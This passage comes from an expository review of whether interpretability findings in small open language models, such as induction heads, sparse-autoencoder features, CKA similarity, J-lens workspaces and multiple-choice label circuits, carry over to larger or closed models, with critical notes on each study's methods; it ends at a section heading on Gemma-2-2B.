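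Even if the difference between the families is real, grouped-query attention may not be the cause. Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, as Venkatesh acknowledges. For factual recall, the prompts differed too, with the Pythia models completing sentences and the Qwen2.5 models answering questions.

A controlled experiment would train pairs of models on the same text in the same order, with the same tokenizer and recipe, changing only how many query heads share each set of keys and values. Sharing reduces the number of parameters, so the researchers would need to add some elsewhere, for instance in the MLPs. They would need several random seeds, and at least four or five sizes to check for a phase transition. They should ablate the outputs of individual query heads, so that ablations are comparable between the two designs, and use averages instead of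 zeros as replacements. If the models with grouped queries still had more concentrated circuits, the type of attention would be the likely cause.

### Comparing numbers in six models

A student workshop paper at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics gives some evidence against a simple effect of attention type. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?". Four were Qwen models, and the others were Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. All six use grouped-query attention, and all answered at least 98% of the questions correctly.

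In Qwen2.5-3B, the two heads with the largest effect on the answer were both in layer 24. On prompts with the two numbers swapped, patching in one head's original output restored 37% of the difference between the "Yes" and "No" scores, and patching in the other's restored 20%. No other head restored more than about 7%. Projected onto their two main directions of variation, the activations for "Yes" and "No" prompts were mixed together before layer 24 and clearly separate after it. Pushing either head's output along its main direction could flip the answer. The other Qwen models also had one or two heads in a middle or late layer that appeared to create this separation.

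In Llama and Gemma, by contrast, the representations of "Yes" and "No" prompts were already separating before the layer with the most important head, so this head seemed to amplify an existing signal. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that these two models spread the computation over more components, and that models can be equally accurate without using the same mechanism.

Their patching results support this less clearly for Llama than for Gemma. Llama's best head restored 23% and its second-best 9%, a sharper contrast than Qwen2.5-7B's 22% and 13%. The projections are also a limited test, because a model could encode the answer in a direction outside the two largest. A classifier trained on all the activations might have found the signal earlier in the Qwen models too.

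The families differ in ways that could matter more than attention. Llama received each four-digit number as two tokens instead of four, so it could not compare the numbers digit by digit from the start. The Llama and Gemma models had also been post-trained to follow instructions. All six models were sensitive to the first digit of each number, which any sensible method of comparison would need. A small Qwen model was a fairly good guide to a larger Qwen model but a poor guide to a model of similar size from another developer.

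### Latent attention and experts

DeepSeek-V3 differs more from Pythia because it uses multi-head latent attention, which compresses each position into a short vector from which all heads reconstruct their keys and values. The model encodes word order separately.

S, Sojitra and Chauhan (*Through the Bottleneck*, 2026) trained a 24-layer model of this kind with 114 million parameters. They found five induction heads, all in layer 12, and suggest that the shared vector pushes such heads into one layer. But they trained only one model, did not compare it with an otherwise identical one that used standard attention, and call their results an initial data point. In Trott's Pythia experiment, a new seed alone moved previous-token heads to another layer, so the location of heads in a single model is weak evidence of the effect of its design.

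DeepSeek-V3 is also a mixture-of-experts model, like many of the largest open models. In such a model, many smaller networks, called experts, take the place of a single MLP. A router sends each token $x$ to a few of them and adds up their outputs:

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i E_i(x),$$

where the weight $g_i$ is zero for every expert $E_i$ that the router did not choose. The attention heads can stay as they were, so a circuit like the one for induction could survive the change. Findings about neurons in MLPs are harder to transfer because the neurons belong to experts that are inactive on most tokens.

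In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested whether neurons in experts are more specialized than those in ordinary MLPs. They compared 12 models on 58 concepts, such as parts of speech, by training classifiers to recognize a concept from a small number of neurons. With a single neuron, classifiers often scored close to the maximum on experts but performed poorly on ordinary MLPs. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters on each token, gave better results than OLMo-7B, which uses all of its parameters. Experts also seemed to specialize in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in mathematical documents.

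The comparison somewhat favors experts. Herbst and colleagues reported the best result from any layer or expert, and a mixture-of-experts model has many more candidates to choose from. They also tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it, so the tokens were already partly sorted.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, studied how mixture-of-experts models recall facts. Qwen 1.5-MoE has shared experts, which process every token, as well as routed ones. With all of its usual experts, the model had the correct answer among its top ten predictions 85% of the time. This fell to 3% with only the shared experts and to zero with only the top routed expert, but reached 82% with the shared experts and the top routed expert together. Li and colleagues infer that the shared experts do general processing and the routed ones add specific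 knowledge. The near-total failures could also reflect general damage to the model, as in Venkatesh's layer 0, since it never ran without either kind of expert during training.

A mixture-of-experts architecture did not always change where recall takes place. In Mixtral, which has this architecture, the MLPs contributed most at about 83% of the model's depth, almost the same depth as in Mistral-7B, a dense model from the same developer. Both studies examined what individual components contain or contribute but did not trace a full circuit from input to answer.

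Attention may also differ between ordinary and mixture-of-experts models. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) cites a finding that in models with about a billion parameters, 43 to 78% of heads attend mainly to the first token of the text, whatever that token is. The share was higher in the ordinary models, but it also varied with the training data.

### When the target's architecture is unknown

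The steps of a simple algorithm depended least on architecture. Mamba completes repeated patterns much as a transformer does, without any of the attention heads that define the transformer's circuit. Some representations are also widely shared, such as the periodic number embeddings that Fu and colleagues found in both GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Models differed much more in the details a researcher would need to locate the mechanism: which components carry out each step, the token and layer at which they act, and how much damage removing them does. Architecture clearly explains some of this variation in Mamba, but nobody has separated its effect from those of data and training among transformers.

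It is therefore reasonable to claim that a closed model with an undisclosed design links tokens to their predecessors and looks up the links. The claim that a few heads in its middle layers do this has much less support, and the model might not have heads in every layer. Venkatesh suggests that large deployed models may be easier to analyze than people assume, because most of them share keys and values between heads. Outsiders cannot check whether a model with an undisclosed design shares them, and the comparison with Pythia does not establish that sharing makes a model easier to analyze.

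Uncertainty about the design also limits confidence that the closed model uses a mechanism M. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that the closed model's architecture resembles the one she studied, and that M is 90% likely if it does and 50% likely if it doesn't. Her overall probability is then $0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.62$. More experiments on the same small architecture could raise the 90% but would do little to change the 30% or the 50%.

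A model's behavior offers some clues to its architecture. A model like Mamba should make mistakes when it has to copy a sequence too long for its fixed state, while a transformer can still look up every token in its context. A model that combines both kinds of layer would be harder to identify this way. The developer could disclose the architecture without releasing any weights, by publishing the type of attention and the number of layers, heads and experts.

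## Shared features and representations, from one-layer models to Claude

Comparing circuits is laborious because researchers have to reverse-engineer each model first. They can compare representations more easily by running the same text through two models, recording the activations and looking for similar patterns, so they have compared many more models this way. But similar representations don't show that two models compute in the same way. The Clock and Pizza algorithms, for example, both start from numbers on a circle but add them differently.

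### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an activation $h$ into a list of feature strengths $\alpha$, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

$$\alpha = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d\,\alpha + b_d.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature. In the classic design, training minimizes

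$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i \alpha_i.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes every active feature. To minimize the loss, the dictionary has to describe each activation accurately with only a few features. Researchers then read the passages on which a feature is most active and give it a name, such as "Hebrew text". The features they find depend on the penalty weight $\lambda$ and the dictionary size, both of which they choose. For example, a single feature for all the months in a small dictionary might be split into twelve in a large one, where each month might have its own.

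Two models' dictionaries have no built-in correspondence, as Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, points out. Feature 100 in one has nothing to do with feature 100 in the other. Comparing directions doesn't help either, since the two activation spaces have different axes and often different numbers of dimensions. Researchers instead compare when the features are active, as Wang, Ge and colleagues did for Mamba and Pythia. Over the tokens $t$ that models A and B both read, the correlation between two features is

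$$r_{ij} = \mathrm{corr}_t\big(\alpha^A_i(t),\, \alpha^B_j(t)\big).$$

The match for feature $i$ is the feature $j$ with the highest correlation. But with tens of thousands of candidates, even a feature without a real counterpart will have a match that correlates with it to some extent, so an average correlation means little without a baseline.

### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied this method to a one-layer transformer. Its MLP had only 512 neurons, most of which responded to unrelated things. The autoencoder broke their activity into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew. The team also trained a second transformer from another random seed. The two models' features resembled each other more than either model's features resembled its own neurons.

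A year later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied the method to the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, a closed commercial model, using dictionaries of up to 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, both in pictures and in text in several languages. When the researchers set this feature to a very high value, Claude described itself as the bridge.

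This is a success for research on small models, because nobody could have known in advance that a method developed on 512 neurons would give readable results in a commercial model. The method carried over, as did the general idea that activations break down into sparse features, but neither paper matched individual features of the one-layer model with features of Claude. Some simple features probably do have counterparts, since any model that reads Hebrew has a use for a Hebrew feature. Claude's dictionary also contained features for code errors and for deception, and the one-layer model gave no reason to expect those in particular.

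### When a failed match means little

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* compares GPT-2 models that differ only in their random seed to learn whether individual neurons recur. Gurnee and colleagues correlated the activity of every pair of neurons across five such models over 100 million tokens. Only 1 to 5% of neurons had a consistent counterpart in the other models. These neurons tended to have a clear role, such as responding to a particular token or to a position in the text.

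That is a low figure for models that differ only in their random seed, and it suggests that neurons are the wrong unit to compare. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared autoencoder features instead, in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*. They paired features from different open models by correlation, then tested whether the relations among features in one model matched those among their partners in the other. For example, if the features for "king" and "queen" point in similar directions in one model, their partners should do so in the other. The similarity was well above that of random pairings, especially in middle layers. This result applies to the features that had a good match, and is weaker evidence about the rest.

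Even an unmatched feature may exist in both models, because autoencoders are unreliable. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained several autoencoders on the same activations of the same model, changing only the random seed. For one dictionary of 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features recurred across seeds. The share depended on the type of autoencoder.

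Differences between autoencoders can therefore lower the match rate between two models. Suppose 25% of a small model's features have a match in a large one. If only 30% would match features from a second autoencoder trained on the same small model, 25% is close to the highest rate one could expect. A fair comparison needs at least two autoencoders per model, to show how much of the mismatch comes from the autoencoders. Wang, Ge and colleagues included such a baseline, and it accounted for most of the gap between Mamba and Pythia.

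Without using autoencoders, Wilam compared how two open coding models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, process the grammar of Python and Rust. For a concept such as the "for" loop, he wrote 50 varied prompts per context and kept the neurons that were active on all of them. He then removed those that were also active when the word "for" appeared outside its grammatical role, such as in a comment. The share that remained measures how much of the model's response is specific to the concept.

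The concepts with a high share were largely the same in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.64 for the 58 Python concepts and 0.67 for the 57 Rust ones. But concept-specific activity peaked around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek, in both programming languages.

Both results need some caution. Wilam explains the ranking partly by how ambiguous each keyword is, which is a property of the programming language that any competent model would reflect. He also counted a neuron as active above the same fixed value in both models. If activations are typically larger in one model, or grow faster from layer to layer, that alone could shift the peak. Still, as with circuits, a researcher could predict what a larger model computes much better than where in the model it does so.

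### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) compared whole representations instead of matching features one by one, and proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of real objects. On this view, text and photographs are like those shadows, and a model that predicts either well enough has to represent the world that produced them.

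The hypothesis predicts that models become more alike as they grow. Huh and colleagues gave three reasons. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger models are better able to find the best of these, and deep networks favor simple solutions, which narrows the choice further. If they are right, the size gap between an open model and a frontier model matters less as models grow, because both converge on the same representations.

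Huh and colleagues' main evidence came from comparing nearest neighbors. For each item, such as a captioned picture, they listed the items that a vision model represents most similarly, did the same with a language model that read the captions, and counted how many items appeared on both lists. Better language models agreed more with vision models. But the agreement reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they left open whether that counts as strong or weak alignment.

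The other common measure is centered kernel alignment, or CKA. Put the activations of one model in a matrix $X$, with a row for each of $n$ prompts and a column for each dimension, and those of the other model in $Y$. After subtracting the average of each column,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \,\lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. In effect, each model produces a table of how similar it finds every pair of prompts, and CKA measures how well the two tables agree, from 0 to 1. It makes no difference if one model's activations are a rotated or uniformly enlarged copy of the other's.

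Suppose two models process four sentences: a statement and a question about cats, and a statement and a question about cars. Model X represents only the topic, as +1 for cats and −1 for cars. Model Y represents the topic in the same way and uses a second dimension to represent whether the sentence is a question. Their CKA is 0.71. If Y represents the topic three times as strongly, CKA rises to 0.99, although X still doesn't represent whether a sentence is a question. Two models can therefore have a high CKA score even if they differ in a weak direction, and that direction may determine the answer.

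### Do larger models only look more alike?

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that model size itself inflates such scores. A wider model has more dimensions, and a deeper one has more layers that could match well by chance.

The effect of width is easy to calculate for CKA. If both models' activations were pure random noise, unrelated to each other and with $p$ dimensions each, their CKA on $n$ prompts would be approximately

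$$\frac{1}{1 + n/p}.$$

With 800 prompts, two unrelated models would score 0.56 if they had 1,000 dimensions and 0.91 if they had 8,192, so two large models with nothing in common would look more alike than two small ones. Real activations vary mainly along a few directions, which reduces this inflation, but nobody can tell from the score alone how much remains.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the items in one model so that they no longer matched those in the other, and recalculated the score each time. They counted only the part of the original score that exceeded these shuffled scores as evidence of similarity. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence on global measures such as CKA disappeared. Agreement about which items are neighbors remained, but agreement about how far apart they are did not. They therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian"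 hypothesis, that models converge on shared neighborhoods.

The weaker version is less useful for claims about frontier models. It supports the guess that a closed model places "Paris" near "Lyon", but not the assumption that the whole map becomes more accurate with every increase in size.

### Agreement before the answer, disagreement after

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, asked whether models that represent problems similarly also solve them similarly. They gave 800 questions on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions to 16 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, from eight families. Most of their results are averages over the 91 pairs among the 14 smaller models.

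Usama and Chang divided each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier, or probe, could first predict from the activations whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it, and it fell by more than 0.4 in 89 of the 91 pairs. They conclude that models encode the input similarly but diverge in how they reason about it.

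The large drop may reflect differences in how the models begin their replies rather than in how they solve the problem. Usama and Chang recorded all activations at the last token of the question, where a model's late layers prepare the first word of its reply. If one model tends to open with "The" and another with "Let's", their late layers will differ even if both solved the problem in the same way. Elsewhere in the paper, Usama and Chang report a CKA of 0.917 for the models' deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274, and they don't explain the discrepancy.

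Usama and Chang also found that models were more alike on questions that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those most got right (0.830). This fits poorly with the Platonic hypothesis, which implies that models should agree where they represent reality well. In mathematics, the relation was reversed (0.76 for hard questions and 0.89 for easy ones). They suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to resemble each other. They admit that they thought of this explanation after seeing the result, and the variety of algorithms that small networks use for addition is a reason to doubt it.

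They conclude that interpretability findings about how models process input, such as induction heads and the recall of facts, should carry over between architectures because CKA is high in early layers, but that findings about reasoning in late layers probably will not. They base this prediction on CKA scores alone and did not test it by looking for any circuit in two models.

In Usama and Chang's control experiment, models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for the same models after training. The nearest-neighbor measure was also higher before training, at 0.592 against 0.435. A likely reason is that random weights roughly preserve which prompts resemble each other, and Usama and Chang also point to constraints that all transformers share. Untrained models have no induction heads and store no facts. Since they can score 0.864 without any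 of the circuits in question, a score of 0.875 in the early layers of trained models cannot show that those circuits are there.

The prediction happens to be right about induction heads, but the evidence is that researchers looked for these heads in many models and found them.

### Looking for Claude's workspace in open models

Most findings in this field start in small open models, but a prominent recent one started in frontier models. In July 2026, Anthropic researchers reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the company's Claude models keep a small set of representations that they can put into words and also use to reason. The name comes from global workspace theory, a theory of human consciousness in which the brain posts a few items at a time to a shared space, where many specialized processes can use them. The researchers compare only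 these functions and take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

To find the representations, the team measured how a small change to the activation $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer, at the same token and at later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

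The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, multiplies an activation by this matrix and then applies the model's usual step for choosing a word. The result is a list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say at some point. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to count to five, for example, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

Each word has its own direction, and the J-space consists of combinations of a few of these directions. Claude still wrote fluently when the team suppressed its J-space, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. The J-space works this way only in a middle band of layers. The team acknowledges that the lens captures the J-space incompletely, since the lens can find only concepts that correspond to a single token.

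Anthropic asked Neel Nanda, who led the study of modular addition, to comment on the paper. With Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, he repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and describes the results in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*:

| Experiment | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping a concept to change what the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
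| Distinct bands of layers | Present, but less clean than in Claude |
| Telling the model to think of something | Moderate success |
| Translation and correcting typos | Replicated |
| Recalling a fact in two steps | Swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step |
| Planning a rhyme, and arithmetic | Failed to replicate |

The result for two-step recall matters most for reasoning. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might first represent France and then Paris. If so, replacing "France" in the middle layers should change the answer more effectively than replacing "Paris", which the model has not computed yet. This happened in Claude, but in Qwen replacing the answer worked better, so the model may simply have combined a general France association with the request for a capital. Nanda suspects his questions were too easy, and says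 the failures on rhyme and arithmetic could be due to mistakes in the replication or to a weaker model.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, used the same Qwen model as a baseline for two smaller models that, unusually, run the same layers several times. Ouro-2.6B passes through its 48 layers four times, and Huginn-0125 repeats a block of four layers, which ran 16 times in this experiment. In both models, Wang and Reid could read representations with the lens, and altering those representations changed the output.

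Ouro and Huginn differed in how researchers could edit their representations. Given a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", Ouro represented Italy in later loops. At the end of each loop, however, it converted the result into something close to words, then rebuilt the representation in the next loop. An edit therefore had to cover every remaining loop, or the original content would return. Huginn carried content forward continuously, but edits worked only within a window of about two repetitions. It reported concepts it had computed itself in 98% of cases but never named one that researchers had inserted.

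Two other attempts had less favorable results. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tested whether the J-space in Qwen 3.6 27B and two Gemma 3 models records who fills which role in a sentence. In preliminary trials that swapped two identities, the probability of the other identity rose by less than half a percentage point in all three models. A forum post, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, reports that the J-lens did worse than an older, simpler tool in all five checks, including one on a larger version of GPT-2.

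Researchers have found parts of the workspace in open models. Three of these four studies used Qwen 3.6 27B, so they are not independent confirmations, for the same reasons that apply to sibling models. The failure in GPT-2 is also ambiguous, because the workspace may need a more capable model or may exist in GPT-2 in a form that the lens cannot read. Researchers can now test more models. *Welcome to the J-Space* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced ready-made lenses for 12 open models within days of Anthropic's report. Nanda's group also made a lens for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, and it seemed to work reasonably well, though they did not check it carefully.

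### Why a shared representation can have different uses

Measures such as CKA compare activations but not the later-layer weights that determine how a model uses them. Imagine two copies of model Y from the example about cats and cars. Both represent the topic and whether the sentence is a question, so their CKA is exactly 1. But the later layers of one copy use only the topic, while those of the other use only whether the sentence is a question. The copies will behave differently, and comparing their shared activations can't reveal this.

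A probe has the same weakness. Usama and Chang trained a probe on one model to predict whether the model's answers would be right, then applied it to another model, where it was correct 66% of the time. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been correct 62.9% of the time, so the models share a little of this information at most. When the researchers removed the corresponding directions from a model's activations, only 1.5% of its answers changed, or 5.5% in a second test on more questions, so the models hardly used what the probe had found. This isn't very surprising, because a model can answer a question without representing whether its answer is right. The result would be more damaging if removing the directions for the content of the question had made equally little difference.

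In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) built small language models from modules that communicate through a workspace, so that they could distinguish different uses of it. One module has information on who holds each object, and another has information on where each person is. When a model is asked "Where is the football?", the second module might receive the holder's name and look up the location itself, or it might receive the finished answer and pass it on.

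To find out, He and Wu ran the model on two stories. In one, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In the other, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. They then took the message from the second story and inserted it while the model was answering the question about the first:

- If the second module ignores the message, the answer is "room".
- If it passes on a finished answer, it is "kitchen".
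- If it takes Bill's name from the message and looks him up in its own memory, it is "hospital".

Two of the trained models differed only in their training data, but one passed on finished answers while the other looked them up. They had the same accuracy and responded in the same way when the researchers cut the channel or ran an ordinary patching experiment. Only the test with three possible answers distinguished them. In the four main models, which looked locations up, the inserted message led to "hospital" or its equivalent in 97% of cases.

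The models had 6.9 million parameters, and He and Wu built the workspace into them, which makes the test much cleaner than it would be in Claude. But the test also worked at a known point of communication in Qwen2.5-1.5B, an ordinary open transformer. The equivalent test for a representation shared by an open and a closed model would be to change it in the same way in both and check whether their answers change in the same way, using cases where different uses of the representation would lead to different answers. Outsiders could run the experiment on the open model, but the closed model's developer would have to run it on the closed one.

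## Two abilities that smaller models lacked: multiple-choice labels and planned rhymes

Even if the J-lens failed on GPT-2 because GPT-2 has no workspace, it is unclear what would follow for Claude. Research on small models usually supports the positive inference that a large model shares a mechanism found in a small one. The negative inference is that a large model lacks something because a small one lacks it. For example, someone might cite a small model that doesn't plan to support doubts that language models can plan. Two abilities show how easily this inference can fail. Researchers studied both inside closed models and then looked for them in smaller open ones.

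### Letters and answers in Chinchilla

A multiple-choice question requires two steps. The model has to work out which answer is right, then give that answer's label, usually A, B, C or D. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied the second step in Chinchilla, a closed model with 70 billion parameters from Google DeepMind, where they worked. They compared it with two smaller versions on MMLU, a benchmark of about 16,000 questions on subjects from high school biology to professional accounting. They scored each model once by the label it preferred and once by the answer text it preferred:

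| Chinchilla model | Accuracy by label | Accuracy by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25% | 27% |
| 7B | 26% | 32% |
| 70B | 68% | 65% |

Guessing gives 25%, so only the 70B model could use the labels. The 7B model did slightly better than chance on the answer text, which suggests that it had some knowledge it could not express as a letter. In a second test, which needed no knowledge, the models only had to pick the option that contained a token named in the question, and again only the 70B model beat chance.

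In a footnote, Lieberum and colleagues suggest that the ability to match answers to letters probably appeared so late because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because the task is inherently hard for neural networks. If so, the ability may not require tens of billions of parameters.

### How the correct letter heads work

Chinchilla 70B has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and an MLP, which makes 5,200 components. From the vector $f$ that a component adds to the residual stream, the team calculated how much it directly favors letter $c$ over the other letters:

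$$\Delta_c = \frac{1}{\mathrm{RMS}}\left[(W_U f)_c - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k \in \{A,B,C,D\}} (W_U f)_k\right].$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix that converts the stream into a score for every token, and RMS is the factor by which the model rescales the stream beforehand. On 128 questions from six topics that Chinchilla was good at, 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the total positive effect on the correct letter. When the team replaced the outputs of all 45 with their outputs on a question with a different correct letter, the model mostly switched to that letter.

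The most informative of the 45 are the "correct letter" heads. Suppose the right answer is "yellow", which is option B. The team's account is then roughly this:

1. Content gatherer heads act at the last token of the prompt. They attend to "yellow" and bring back information about which option it is.
2. The correct letter heads turn this information into a query for the second item in the list. The key at each label encodes that label's place in the list, so the query matches the key at "B".
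3. The correct letter heads attend to "B" and raise its score.

A transformer processes text from left to right, so its representation of the label "B" can't contain information about the word "yellow" that follows. To connect the two, the heads must use something like a position in the list. Lieberum and colleagues did not verify every connection in this account or examine how Chinchilla identifies "yellow" as the right answer. But these steps don't obviously require a huge network. Merullo and colleagues found that GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, uses a similar combination of heads to pick a color from a list, although it often picks the wrong one.

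### Unfamiliar labels

If the heads identify the "Nth item", changing the labels shouldn't matter. To test this, the team compressed the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions, which didn't reduce performance on ordinary questions, and then tried the compressed heads on altered questions. Removing the prompt's opening sentence or separating the options with semicolons made little difference. But with random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B and P, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla did badly even before any intervention, and the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing.

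"Nth item" is therefore only part of the explanation, and the heads also depend on something specific to the letters A, B, C and D. Training data explains this more easily than size does, since a network with 70 billion parameters surely has the capacity to represent the numbers 1 to 4. However, the team had to reword the prompt for numbered options, and the new wording may have contributed to the failure.

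### The same task at 1.5 billion parameters

A year later, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, found the ability in much smaller open models. One of their tests, Colors, states the answer in the prompt: "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" The model then has to give the label of the right color from four options. All the models answered perfectly when they could write the color itself, so any errors on Colors came from the multiple-choice format. The team put the correct answer in each of the four positions and used A/B/C/D, 1/2/3/4 and Q/Z/R/X as labels.

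Most of the models could do Colors with all three sets of labels, and many scored perfectly or nearly so, although they did far worse on MMLU. The team chose Qwen 2.5 1.5B for closer study because it performed well enough on Colors, MMLU and a third benchmark. It has less than a quarter of the parameters of the Chinchilla model that could not use labels at all.

Olmo 7B Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, uses a mechanism similar in outline to Chinchilla's. Patching showed that its choice of letter depends on layer 24 of 32, mainly on a single attention head there. In later layers, one to four of the 32 heads per layer noticeably raise the chosen letter's score. Olmo's MLPs raise the scores of all four letters about equally, whereas most of the important MLPs in Chinchilla favored one or two particular letters.

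The small models also treat the letters A to D differently from other labels. When the labels were Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and Qwen first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt. They switched to the correct label only in layer 29 of 32 in Olmo and layer 23 of 28 in Qwen. Wiegreffe and colleagues did not test whether any of the heads select the Nth item, so the small models are similar to Chinchilla in function, but the details could differ.

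They also measured the base version of Olmo 7B at different points in training. Between steps 80,000 and 100,000, its accuracy on Colors rose from near chance to nearly 100%. The number of parameters didn't change, so size cannot explain why the earlier checkpoint failed. Nobody has retrained Chinchilla 7B on more multiple-choice questions, and the exact reason for its failure is unknown. But Olmo and Qwen show that 7 billion parameters are more than enough for the task.

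### What an absence is worth

A mechanism's absence from a small model is evidence against it in a large model only to the extent that the small model should have had it too. Suppose someone starts with even odds that a frontier model matches answers to labels by the Nth-item method. A small model that can't use labels will lack that method whether or not the frontier model has it, so its absence there has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds even.

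Now suppose the small model uses labels well, and has a 60% chance of having the method if the frontier model does and a 20% chance if the frontier model doesn't. The chance that the small model lacks the method is then 40% in the first case and 80% in the second, so finding that it lacks the method shifts the odds that the frontier model has it to 1 to 2, or a probability of 33%. The percentages are invented, but they show why a failed search is stronger evidence in a competent model than in an incompetent one. Even then, the search has to be good enough to find the method if it is there.

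### Attribution graphs

The second ability, planning a rhyme, came to light through attribution graphs, which show how features influence each other on a single prompt. To make one, researchers first train transcoders. These resemble sparse autoencoders, but they predict the output $m$ of an MLP from its input $h$ instead of reconstructing $h$:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{m} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

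Only a few of the features in $z$ are active at a time. The researchers replace the MLPs with the transcoders and fix the attention patterns at their values for the prompt. They can then calculate how much each active feature directly raises each later one, discard the weak connections and group similar features by hand. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the method on an 18-layer language model, and Lindsey and colleagues used it to study Claude 3.5 Haiku.

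When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, Claude activates features for Texas, which help activate features for saying "Austin". The graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so Claude reasons in two steps and uses an association at the same time. Because the transcoders only approximate the model, a graph is a hypothesis, which researchers test by changing the features in the real model.

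The method has considerable limitations. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs don't show why attention heads attend where they do, and they can split a larger structure into pieces. For addition, for instance, they show lookup tables where Kantamneni and Tegmark found a helix.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

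Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the newline token between the two lines. There, before Claude had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two candidate rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit". The team had expected Claude to improvise and choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

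When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline, Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The intervention changed the last word and the words leading up to it. In the original line, the "rabbit" features had activated features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". Adding features for "green" at the newline made Claude end the carrot couplet with that word, even though it doesn't rhyme. Adding them at any other token had no effect.

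They then added the features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and Claude ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. After a first line about moonlight, for example, it wrote about "the path of a lone white rabbit". These experiments are strong evidence that Claude can compose a line to end with a word it has already represented. It is less certain how often Claude does this without intervention, because the team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Claude may improvise the rest, or the transcoder may have missed the features.

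*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning, and the carrot couplet meets both. The first, forward planning, is that a model represents a word in advance and this representation causes it to write that word later. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation also shapes the words in between so that they lead up to the planned one. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin" and go on to write it, but this is not backward planning, because the model would write "is" next in any case.

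### Rhymes and code in Gemma-2-2B

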